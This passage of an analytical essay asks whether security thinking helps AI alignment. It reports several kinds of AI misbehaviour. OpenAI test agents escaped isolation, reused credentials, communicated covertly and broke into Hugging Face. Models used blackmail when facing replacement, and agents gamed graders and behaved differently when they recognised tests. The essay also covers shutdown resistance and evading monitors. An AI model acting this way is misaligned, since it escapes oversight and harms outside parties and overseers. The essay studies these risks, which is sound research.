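| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but the runs alone can't establish that. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

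The formula holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. A thousand runs of one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts, and runs by agents that can read each other's messages, as OpenAI's could, aren't independent. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, in which case more runs of the same kind won't help.

Retesting can mislead too. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 runs. If a developer tries ten repairs, none of which lowers that rate, and keeps whichever version passes, the chance that at least one gets through is

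1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on fresh tasks. The bound also applies only to the version tested. A customer who fine-tunes the model afterwards changes its weights, so they need to start counting again.

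## Does the security engineer's way of thinking help alignment?

Passing tests is weak evidence about situations the tests left out, and security engineers spend much of their time looking for such situations. They ask how someone could make a system fail, and they distrust any safety that rests on unproven assumptions. This habit is known as the security mindset. Some alignment researchers have recommended it for years. Others think it misleads, because training a model isn't a contest against an opponent.

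### Ants by post

In *The Security Mindset*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) illustrates this way of thinking with a toy ant farm. The box contained no ants, only a card where the buyer wrote the address the company should send them to. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote down. He argues that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail.

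Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers study failure too. One replied that engineers mostly ask what a flood or a lightning strike would do to a structure, while security professionals ask what an intelligent being could do on purpose. The same reader added that the engineer is often the better one to listen to, because natural failures can be orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones. Much of the argument about alignment is over whether a trained model's failures are more like the natural kind or the malicious kind.

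The best-known case for applying the security mindset to AI is *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It divides the mindset into two skills. One, ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer who worries that someone will read the password file might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little, because a flaw that lets an attacker read the disk directly probably exposes all of them.

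The deeper skill is to remove the assumption that nobody can read the file. The computer can store a one-way hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from a password but hard to turn back into one. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still can't log in.

### Strong optimisation finds rare flaws

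Yudkowsky's dialogue imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input is one of these with probability

10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

Testing a billion random inputs per second wouldn't make the program misbehave before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may still find a bad input. But the security professional in the dialogue says that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Any process that selects strongly for unusual outcomes can find flaws that random testing would miss.

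This applies to language models too. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a model's programs cheats on its tests, and that cheats always get the highest scores. A tester who reads 100 programs at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a cheat. If the developer has the model write n programs for a task and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a cheat is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

| Programs written per task | Chance of keeping a cheat |
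|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

The model is the same in every row, and nobody is attacking it. Training also selects for high scores, but it changes the model, so cheats become more common over time.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that existing alignment proposals face a serious problem because all contemporary machine-learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack. One reason to agree is that developers often train one model to get high scores from another, which turns training into a search for the second model's weak points.

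Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejected the comparison with security in 2023. He argued that attackers adapt to a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks until it blocks almost none, but gradient descent (the usual training procedure) doesn't change its tendencies to defeat an alignment technique. He therefore considered a technique that produces a model with good values 99% of the time close to a full solution. He accepted that some users attack models, but said the models weren't trying to jailbreak themselves.

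Pope also thinks intuitions from security transfer badly to machine learning. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model does little harm, and researchers can add the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs to get a model good at several tasks. Similar changes to the steps of a cryptographic protocol would usually ruin it.

His 99% refers to training runs, not to actions. A model that behaved well in 99% of its tasks and did a million tasks a day would misbehave 10,000 times a day. Even on Pope's reading, a developer who trains only one model needs a way to tell whether it is the one in a hundred that went wrong.

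The evidence since 2023 supports Pope on fine-tuning. Models that lost their refusals through harmless training didn't resist repair, and a handful of safety examples often restored the refusals. Reinforcement learning fits his argument less well, because it can favour cheats that a monitor misses even when nothing is trying to evade the monitor. Pope was also writing when developers trained language models mostly to predict text. They used relatively little reinforcement learning, which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found makes models game their tasks more often.

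The July break-in at Hugging Face partly supports each side. Pope's advice for avoiding bad values was not to reward an AI for bad actions, which he admitted isn't easy. OpenAI had rewarded an agent for taking full control of a machine to change a timestamp, so by his reasoning the trouble began with an ordinary error in the reward. But when OpenAI's staff blocked the routes its agents had used, the agents found others. Pope had accepted that a bad enough alignment failure would create an adversary, but denied that this possibility made current alignment work adversarial. For anyone running agents like OpenAI's, that work is now partly adversarial.

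### When a model can recognise a test

Ordinary testing assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share m of real tasks, but recognises a share r of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will then see misbehaviour at a rate of

m × (1 − r)

If m is 1% and r is 90%, that rate is 0.1%. The model would pass 300 tests without a failure about 74% of the time, compared with about 5% if it couldn't recognise any tests. The argument for the security mindset is that testers can't easily measure r, so they should assume the model may be recognising tests.

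Some evidence supports this. Højmark and colleagues found that the behaviour of a late version of o3 depended on what the model believed its grader rewarded. Tracking a grader is part of what a model would need to behave well only under observation, though it is not the same thing.

Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, replied to worries of this kind in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". They mainly argued that developers have advantages over an AI that nobody has over a human being. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, quotes and disputes several of these advantages. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that having a model's weights is very different from understanding what they do.

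| Claimed advantage | Objection | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can change any part of a network directly | Having the weights isn't the same as understanding them (*Quick takes*) | Suppressing a single internal feature nearly undid emergent misalignment in open models |
| Developers control everything the model perceives | A model may work out something new just by thinking (Byrnes) | OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a test that was meant to be isolated |
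| Developers can reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment exactly | A model that keeps learning in use is no longer the one they tested (Byrnes) | After July, OpenAI tested its models with different instructions and found a large change in behaviour |
| Gradient descent dismantles secret plans, because the circuitry could do something useful | People can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it (Byrnes) | Models trained on insecure code under an "evil" instruction behaved well by default, until a prompt called them evil |

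The ability to repeat experiments is an advantage. After a break-in, a company can't reset the burglar's memory and see what he does under other instructions. OpenAI could do something close to this with its agents.

The last row is weaker evidence for Byrnes than it looks, because training had rewarded the insecure code under the "evil" instruction, so gradient descent favoured keeping the behaviour. The row does show that a model can behave well by default and still have bad behaviour that a tester would need the right prompt to find.

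Part of the dispute was about the term "white box", which Belrose and Pope used for AI systems. Pope complained in a reply to *Quick takes* that its author had misunderstood the point. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose explained that developers directly update a model's neural circuitry, which they can do without being able to read it. This answers the objection about understanding, but gradient descent works from the errors that training measures, so it has nothing to correct if a model behaves well whenever training measures its behaviour. Belrose and Pope could reply that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and that a hidden plan adds needless complexity. Whether that tendency is strong enough to prevent hidden plans is an empirical question.

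Byrnes also asked Belrose and Pope to disavow the essay if the most powerful future systems turned out to learn very differently from today's language models. Belrose flatly denied that their arguments depended on today's models. If a system learns continuously, she wrote, developers can let it learn during their experiments and see what happens. Another commenter argued similarly that someone who had studied a person's mind for a year wouldn't have to discard everything they had learned because that person had read the morning paper. Byrnes answered that the better comparison is how a person's values change over years.

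*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that developers won't be able to convince a sufficiently capable AI that a simulation is the real world. So far, AIs haven't consistently seen through simulations. The agents in July were apparently wrong about how OpenAI would score them, though that error made their behaviour worse. Some researchers therefore plan for models they can't trust, and look for monitoring and restrictions that would work even if a model tried to get round them.

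### One strong wall or several weak ones

Least privilege and layered defences limit the damage whatever its cause, so they need no theory of what a model wants.

MIRI takes this further and recommends that an AI system use only the methods its operator has approved, instead of any method the operator hasn't forbidden. If the system suddenly becomes more capable, it should stop until a programmer has checked the change. The operator then doesn't have to notice the danger and press a button in time. Yudkowsky recalls that someone dismissed the worry behind this because an AI was unlikely to improve so fast. He replied that nobody should have to guess how fast an AI will improve if its design can be safe at any speed.

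But the same dialogue casts doubt on defences that consist only of layers. An amateur might encrypt a message with twenty homemade codes, thinking that they can't all be weak, and a professional would break them all in an afternoon. MIRI wants one main defence that should hold on its own, with the others as fallbacks. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* similarly argues that a small improvement in transparency from tools for looking inside models can make a system more useful without making it more secure.

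Yudkowsky thinks the main defence with a very capable AI has to be that the system isn't trying to cause harm. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes his phrase "niceness as the first line of defense". In his view, developers who rely on defeating an AI more intelligent than they are have already made a mistake. Pope agrees that developers should avoid creating hostile intelligences, but disagrees with Yudkowsky about how difficult that is.

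Alignment has no equivalent of the hash. A programmer can explain in a few sentences why storing hashes is safer than storing passwords, but nobody can yet give such an explanation of why a large language model will behave well. Byrnes suggests that it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model wrote "apple" instead of "banana", whereas an aircraft's designers could probably explain its odd behaviour fairly quickly. One commenter expects good tools for such questions within a decade. For now, developers mostly have the weaker layers that Yudkowsky distrusts.

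His reason for distrusting them was visible in July, when the credentials one agent found also worked for the others, much as one flaw in a disk exposes all seven keys.

Defences can also have side effects. Belrose argues that too much training against manipulation may lead a model to see its users as adversaries. Her example is a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing Chat told a user that its rules mattered more than not harming that user. A single conversation doesn't establish what caused the reply, and her objection applies only to changes in the model itself. Removing an agent's access to a database doesn't change its attitude to users, though it may make the agent less useful.

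### Taking harmless failures seriously

Security engineers also pay attention to faults that do no obvious damage. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* uses the ant farm to introduce this habit, and MIRI quotes its later example of companies that sent email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com. The companies didn't own that domain and presumably thought replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered it and began receiving the replies, some containing bank statements or details of military bases in Iraq. The companies could have avoided this, even without predicting it, by using only domains they controlled.

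OpenAI's message boards began with a similarly harmless note in which one agent asked others for a file. A developer with ordinary paranoia might have decided that other problems were more urgent and moved on. Someone with the deeper skill would have seen that agents meant to work separately could communicate.

MIRI suggests writing down the facts that a system's safety depends on, in language that doesn't mention success or failure. For the July test, "no agent can write to a place that another agent can read" would be a better entry than "the isolation works", because an engineer could check it and would have found it false.

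It's harder to apply this habit to the model itself. The OpenBSD project, which builds a secure operating system, treats any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole, because a crash proves that the programmers misunderstood their own code. Language models do odd things all the time, and nobody has a detailed account of how they work that an odd answer could disprove. A developer who treated every strange answer as critical would never release anything. The habit seems most useful for the software around a model, where engineers intended particular behaviour and can tell when the software departs from it.

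*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue, says the mindset matters most when a system is so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices. AI agents fit that description well, which also means their builders have fewer established defences to copy. Thinking like a security engineer may therefore help them identify risks before it helps them work out what to do.

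### Trying to provoke misbehaviour

Researchers can also apply the security mindset by acting as the attacker and trying to make a model misbehave. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has described one version, in which a team searches for inputs that lead a model to do something unacceptable and the developers then train the model on those inputs. He thought this was the most promising way to make models withstand hostile inputs. A common objection is that the team would have to find every weakness that a future opponent could find, and the opponent may be more intelligent than the team.

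The objection is strongest if the aim is a model that no input can corrupt. Christiano's definition of alignment is weaker. A human assistant who is trying to do what the employer wants counts as aligned, even though a clever fraudster could fool them. Pope similarly thinks it matters more whether a system steers towards or away from situations that would break its values. On this view, a successful jailbreak shows that a model can be fooled, but not what it does when nobody is fooling it.

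Anthropic's insider-threat experiments of 2025 tested something closer to that. Models acted as agents in fictional companies, with access to company email, and some used blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict with their assigned goal. Critics called the scenarios contrived, and Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with an actor playing a gangster applies here too.

The criticism is important for estimating how often such behaviour would occur. The rate in everyday use is roughly

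(share of tasks that create such a situation) × (share of those in which the model misbehaves)

If a model resorted to blackmail in half of the contrived cases, but only one real task in ten million resembled them, it would do so about once in 20 million tasks. An experiment of this kind measures only how often the model resorts to blackmail in the contrived cases.

The criticism does less to weaken the finding that models can behave this way at all. In security, one successful attack disproves the claim that a system can't be broken, however odd the attack looks. The first factor can also change, because an attacker who can email an agent could invent a threat to its goals and plant compromising information for it to find. The attacker could then create, whenever they wanted, a situation that almost never arises by chance.

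The July break-in also weakens the suspicion that serious misbehaviour appears only when experimenters look for it. OpenAI's test was artificial too, but OpenAI hadn't designed it to provoke an attack on another company. Tests that imitate ordinary conditions, such as impossible tasks and faulty incentives, may be more informative about everyday risk than dramatic blackmail scenarios.

Another weakness of adversarial testing is that testers usually don't know what they have missed. Blind auditing addresses this by having one team train a hidden flaw into a model, which other teams then look for without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the flaw, it can count how often the auditors fail to find it. It can also give the auditing teams different tools, such as access to the weights or the training data, and compare the results. That would partly settle the argument with Belrose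 and Pope over how much seeing inside a model helps in practice.

Auditors who find nine out of ten planted flaws may find far fewer of the flaws that training produces by accident, because somebody had to think of each planted one. Auditors who know they are taking part in an exercise also expect to find something. By contrast, the hacking test gave the staff who responded to OpenAI's first warning in June a reassuring explanation for what they saw.

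## Where does security framing mislead?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the best-known case for the security mindset in AI, also argues that developers should never have to outwit their own systems. In Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, he proposes designing advanced AI so that it never comes into conflict with the people who operate it. Other critics object that security language diverts effort from the causes of bad behaviour, presents developers as victims, or teaches models to act as opponents.

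### A search for ways out

Suppose a developer doesn't want an AI to use the internet. A security engineer would disconnect its computers. Yudkowsky would first ask how to build an AI that wouldn't try to do anything online even if it were connected. The developer can then disconnect it anyway, much as engineers put a containment shell around a nuclear reactor they don't expect to melt down. If the AI tries to escape, the developer should be surprised and find out which assumption failed, even if the barrier held.

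This argument treats an AI as a search through possible strategies, so a developer who relies mainly on a barrier is running a search for ways out and hoping it finds none. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of an escape, and 100 attempts give about 10%. Making the barrier ten times stronger would help as much as cutting the attempts tenfold. But a developer can often count attempts by watching what the agents do, whereas the barrier's strength depends partly on routes nobody has thought of.

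The principle is mostly consistent with the security mindset. A programmer who stores hashes no longer relies on keeping the password file secret, and a developer whose AI doesn't look for the internet no longer relies on the disconnected cable. Both imagine an opponent to check a design, and the principle only forbids building a real one. Arbital also lists an "omnipotence test", which asks whether an AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. The test makes a very pessimistic assumption about the AI's power to find out whether its goals are safe.

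The security mindset and the principle conflict more when a team already has a model it can't fully trust. The security mindset then favours monitoring and restrictions. The principle treats these as fallbacks, but they are often the only part the team knows how to build.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that nobody knows how to follow his principle, which his own example of a shutdown button illustrates. An AI that wants to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. The obvious repairs each leave a problem:

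| Repair | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Make the AI want the button to exist | It wants nobody to press the button |
| Make it want people to press the button when they wish to | It tries to influence what they wish |
| Make it want to shut down after somebody presses the button | It builds a second agent to fetch the coffee |
| Keep it from thinking about the button | An accurate picture of the world includes the button |

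Arbital calls the implementation "a major open problem", because a search that developers want often includes other searches they don't want. Reward hacking is a simpler version of the same problem, because developers have no general way to search for programs that pass tests without also searching for programs that cheat.

The principle therefore shows where to look for a fault but gives little help with repairing it. OpenAI's failed repair in July, for example, rebuilt the barrier but left the model's habits in place. OpenAI couldn't have removed those habits in the two days before testing resumed, though, and a better monitor might have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

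### Where the effort goes

A team that thinks of a model as a threat may put most of its effort into detecting and containing the threat, and neglect the data and rewards that produced it. Recent US guidance shows this tendency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA (the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure), gives AI developers ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaks its operator's limits through significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed.

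The guidance is about failures without an attacker, but most of its remedies come from conventional security. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should restrict agents' access, monitor them at several levels, set traps that reveal an escape, preserve evidence, shut down similar agents and notify anyone affected. None of the ten headings covers finding the training tasks that reward such behaviour. The closest advice, on recovery, is that if an incident happens during training, developers should avoid reinforcing the behaviour behind it or making that behaviour harder to detect.

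It would be unfair to expect much more from incident-response guidance. Some of its practices would also help researchers find causes. Developers who keep a model's weights, earlier versions and written reasoning can check when a tendency first appeared, as OpenAI did after July.

Public spending gives another view of the balance. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in computer systems, £60 million for a national "cyber shield" and an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. techUK's *Budget Bytes*, from a technology trade association, groups these together as more than £415 million for AI security. The first three items make up

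(165 + 70 + 60) / 415 ≈ 71%

of that sum, and they deal mainly with biological threats and with weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The money for the institute is for testing, research and technical standards, which could include work on alignment. Professional Security's *Budget comments* adds that the Budget gives £40 million to a new unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving AI agents.

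This split is only weak evidence that money has moved away from alignment because of security language. Britain would need defences against pathogens and hackers whatever it called its AI institute, and a laboratory can cost far more than research grants without being a higher priority.

How AI companies divide their own effort is harder to see from outside. OpenAI's rebuilding of its shared service is an example of the problem critics describe. Google DeepMind's published plan is a counterexample, because it borrows the idea of an untrusted insider from security but still puts better oversight during training first.

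### Two institutes change their names

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, nonetheless said that its work "won't change".

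Kyle's fuller statement ten days later, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), allowed for failures without an attacker. He cited a warning that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and said the institute would be critical to understanding those risks.

Critics read the change differently. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described it as a turn towards defence and national security, and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called it a significant departure from the 2023 mandate.

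The institute's funding for alignment grew after the change. On 30 July 2025, the AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million. In the UK government's press release, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund had passed £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

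That growth may not have lasted. The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* calls a similar programme that year unlikely. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants. The figures cover only this fund, which includes money from companies and charities, so they don't show how many of the institute's own staff work on alignment.

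The institute's new name did come with a limit on its focus, which excludes some failures without an attacker. Seth and colleagues' loan assistant, which justified decisions by sex or religion, would fall outside that focus because its failure is one of bias. Kyle told Parliament that questions of bias had never been central to the institute and that other programmes in his department dealt with them.

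The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025, and its new description left less room for alignment. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the US Department of Commerce said the centre's evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre would also look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. The statement didn't mention alignment. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw the change as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition.

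The description was nonetheless a poor guide to what the centre did next. Seven months later, the centre asked the public about uncompromised models that game their specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and under that name it helped write the guidance on control incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the centre's parent institute, NIST, also covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks.

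Outsiders can't easily tell whether the American centre's alignment research has shrunk. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an earlier report of a plan to move three senior officials there. These problems probably limit the centre's research more than the words in its name do.

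### Who is responsible for a "rogue" agent?

A company whose employee steals from a customer can present itself as partly a victim. Words such as "rogue" and "insider" can suggest the same about an AI developer. Professional Security reports, for example, that the UK Budget's money for the new unit is for responding to "rogue agentic incidents". But OpenAI chose the tasks that trained its agents, gave the agents a test with apparently impossible problems and switched off the filters on hacking. Under Yudkowsky's principle, everything that happens inside the computer is "in some sense, our fault and our choice", because even code that an AI modifies descends from code that people wrote.

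TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes an Anthropic case where "rogue" would be especially misleading. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. Their instructions described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet. A model that attacks a company it has reason to think is imaginary may still be behaving badly, but human error put a real company within its reach.

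According to the same piece, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. The author's own tally is above 80. One Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach there. The companies were responsible for watching their agents and telling the people affected, whatever the agents were trying to do.

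Mitiga's co-founder also complains that the US guidance addresses companies that run agents and neglects those that agents harm. He has a commercial interest in companies buying more protection, but he is right that the guidance wasn't written for most of the parties he lists, because they weren't training or testing an agent themselves.

The guidance could influence who pays for such harm. A developer can't establish that it took reasonable care just by blaming the agent for an "uninstructed" action. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the ten practices, though voluntary, to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. The practices include a warning that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so a developer would find it harder to call an escape unforeseeable.

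There is a good reason to keep describing some models as agents anyway, which is that the description predicts what they do. Three descriptions of the July break-in are all accurate to some extent, but they direct attention to different things:

| Description | Useful prediction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agents went rogue | Agents may break the rules again | OpenAI's choices in training and testing |
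| The agents wanted to know how the scorer worked | If staff close one route, the agents will try others | Why the agents cared so much about the scorer |
| OpenAI rewarded a model for going beyond its tasks' limits | Models trained on the same tasks may do the same | How the agents adapted during the test |

Staff who thought only of faulty software might have expected the break-outs to end once they fixed the vulnerabilities. Comparing the agent to an insider would have served them better, and the comparison need not excuse OpenAI. Employers often have to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even when the employees disobeyed instructions. A company also selects and trains its insiders and gives them access, so the comparison can count against a developer as easily as for one. The word "rogue" is harder to defend, because it blames the agent without helping much to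 predict its behavior.

Describing a model as an agent is less helpful for failures in which the model doesn't adapt, such as when it stops refusing harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. In that case, the description would also draw attention away from the developer's failure to retest the model.

### Can writing about hostile AI make a model hostile?

Language models learn from a great deal of writing about AI, from science fiction to technical papers on deception and reward hacking. Security writing that treats models as untrusted insiders adds to this material. Some researchers worry that a model asked to act as an AI assistant will imitate the AIs described in its training data. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has called this self-fulfilling misalignment.

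Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled study of this hypothesis. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality material. One model received ordinary data. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI with a filter that flagged about 9% of the web text. The other two received ordinary data plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a difficult choice. The AIs took the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

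The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. The researchers had generated documents about similar situations for 2,671 of the questions, with an average of nearly 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

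| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents on misaligned AI had a small effect. Choosing at random would produce the misaligned action 50% of the time, so an average of 51% doesn't by itself suggest that the model was acting as an enemy. The increase also disappeared on questions without matching documents.

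The increase from 45% to 51% is probably not an accident of which questions the researchers happened to ask. If the 2,671 questions were independent, the standard error of a rate near 45% would be

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 2,671) ≈ 1 percentage point

A larger uncertainty is that Tice and colleagues don't know how much two models trained on the same data would differ by chance. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, which was too much computing time for them to repeat.

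The filtered model supports the objection more strongly, because its score fell on both sets of questions without any invented documents. Ordinary writing about AI may therefore make models somewhat worse. But the filter removed friendly and neutral discussion of AI along with the hostile kind, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of portraying AI as an enemy.

The researchers then trained all four models to be assistants, using conversations and human-style preferences that included safety examples. After this training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. When they added such documents only near the end of the earlier training, some of the increase in misaligned choices remained after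 the assistant training. The order of training seems to matter, but they don't have a clear explanation for why.

The benefit of the aligned documents was larger and lasted better. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the assistant trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the assistant trained on ordinary data. The documents often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. At least in this experiment, a model could therefore learn about threats without becoming more likely to carry them out, if its training data also described AIs that choose well.

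These results apply to small models answering short questions. Tice and colleagues' models weren't capable enough for long tasks with tools, and the researchers didn't use the reinforcement learning that teaches current models to reason and, in some cases, to cheat. In their tests, training on extra text about aligned AI also didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment. In other work, training on invented documents changed how versions of o3 wrote code, but it didn't prevent emergent misalignment in *Shallow Beliefs*.

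The objection therefore supports changing training data more than it supports changing what people publish. Adding aligned documents in only the last 1% of the earlier training reduced misaligned choices to 15% in the finished assistant, compared with 13% when the documents were included throughout. It also lowered average ability across seven tests by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues think developers may still need to filter some material, such as detailed discussions of how monitors read a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being monitored. A developer can remove these discussions from its own training data, and security teams elsewhere can still read them.
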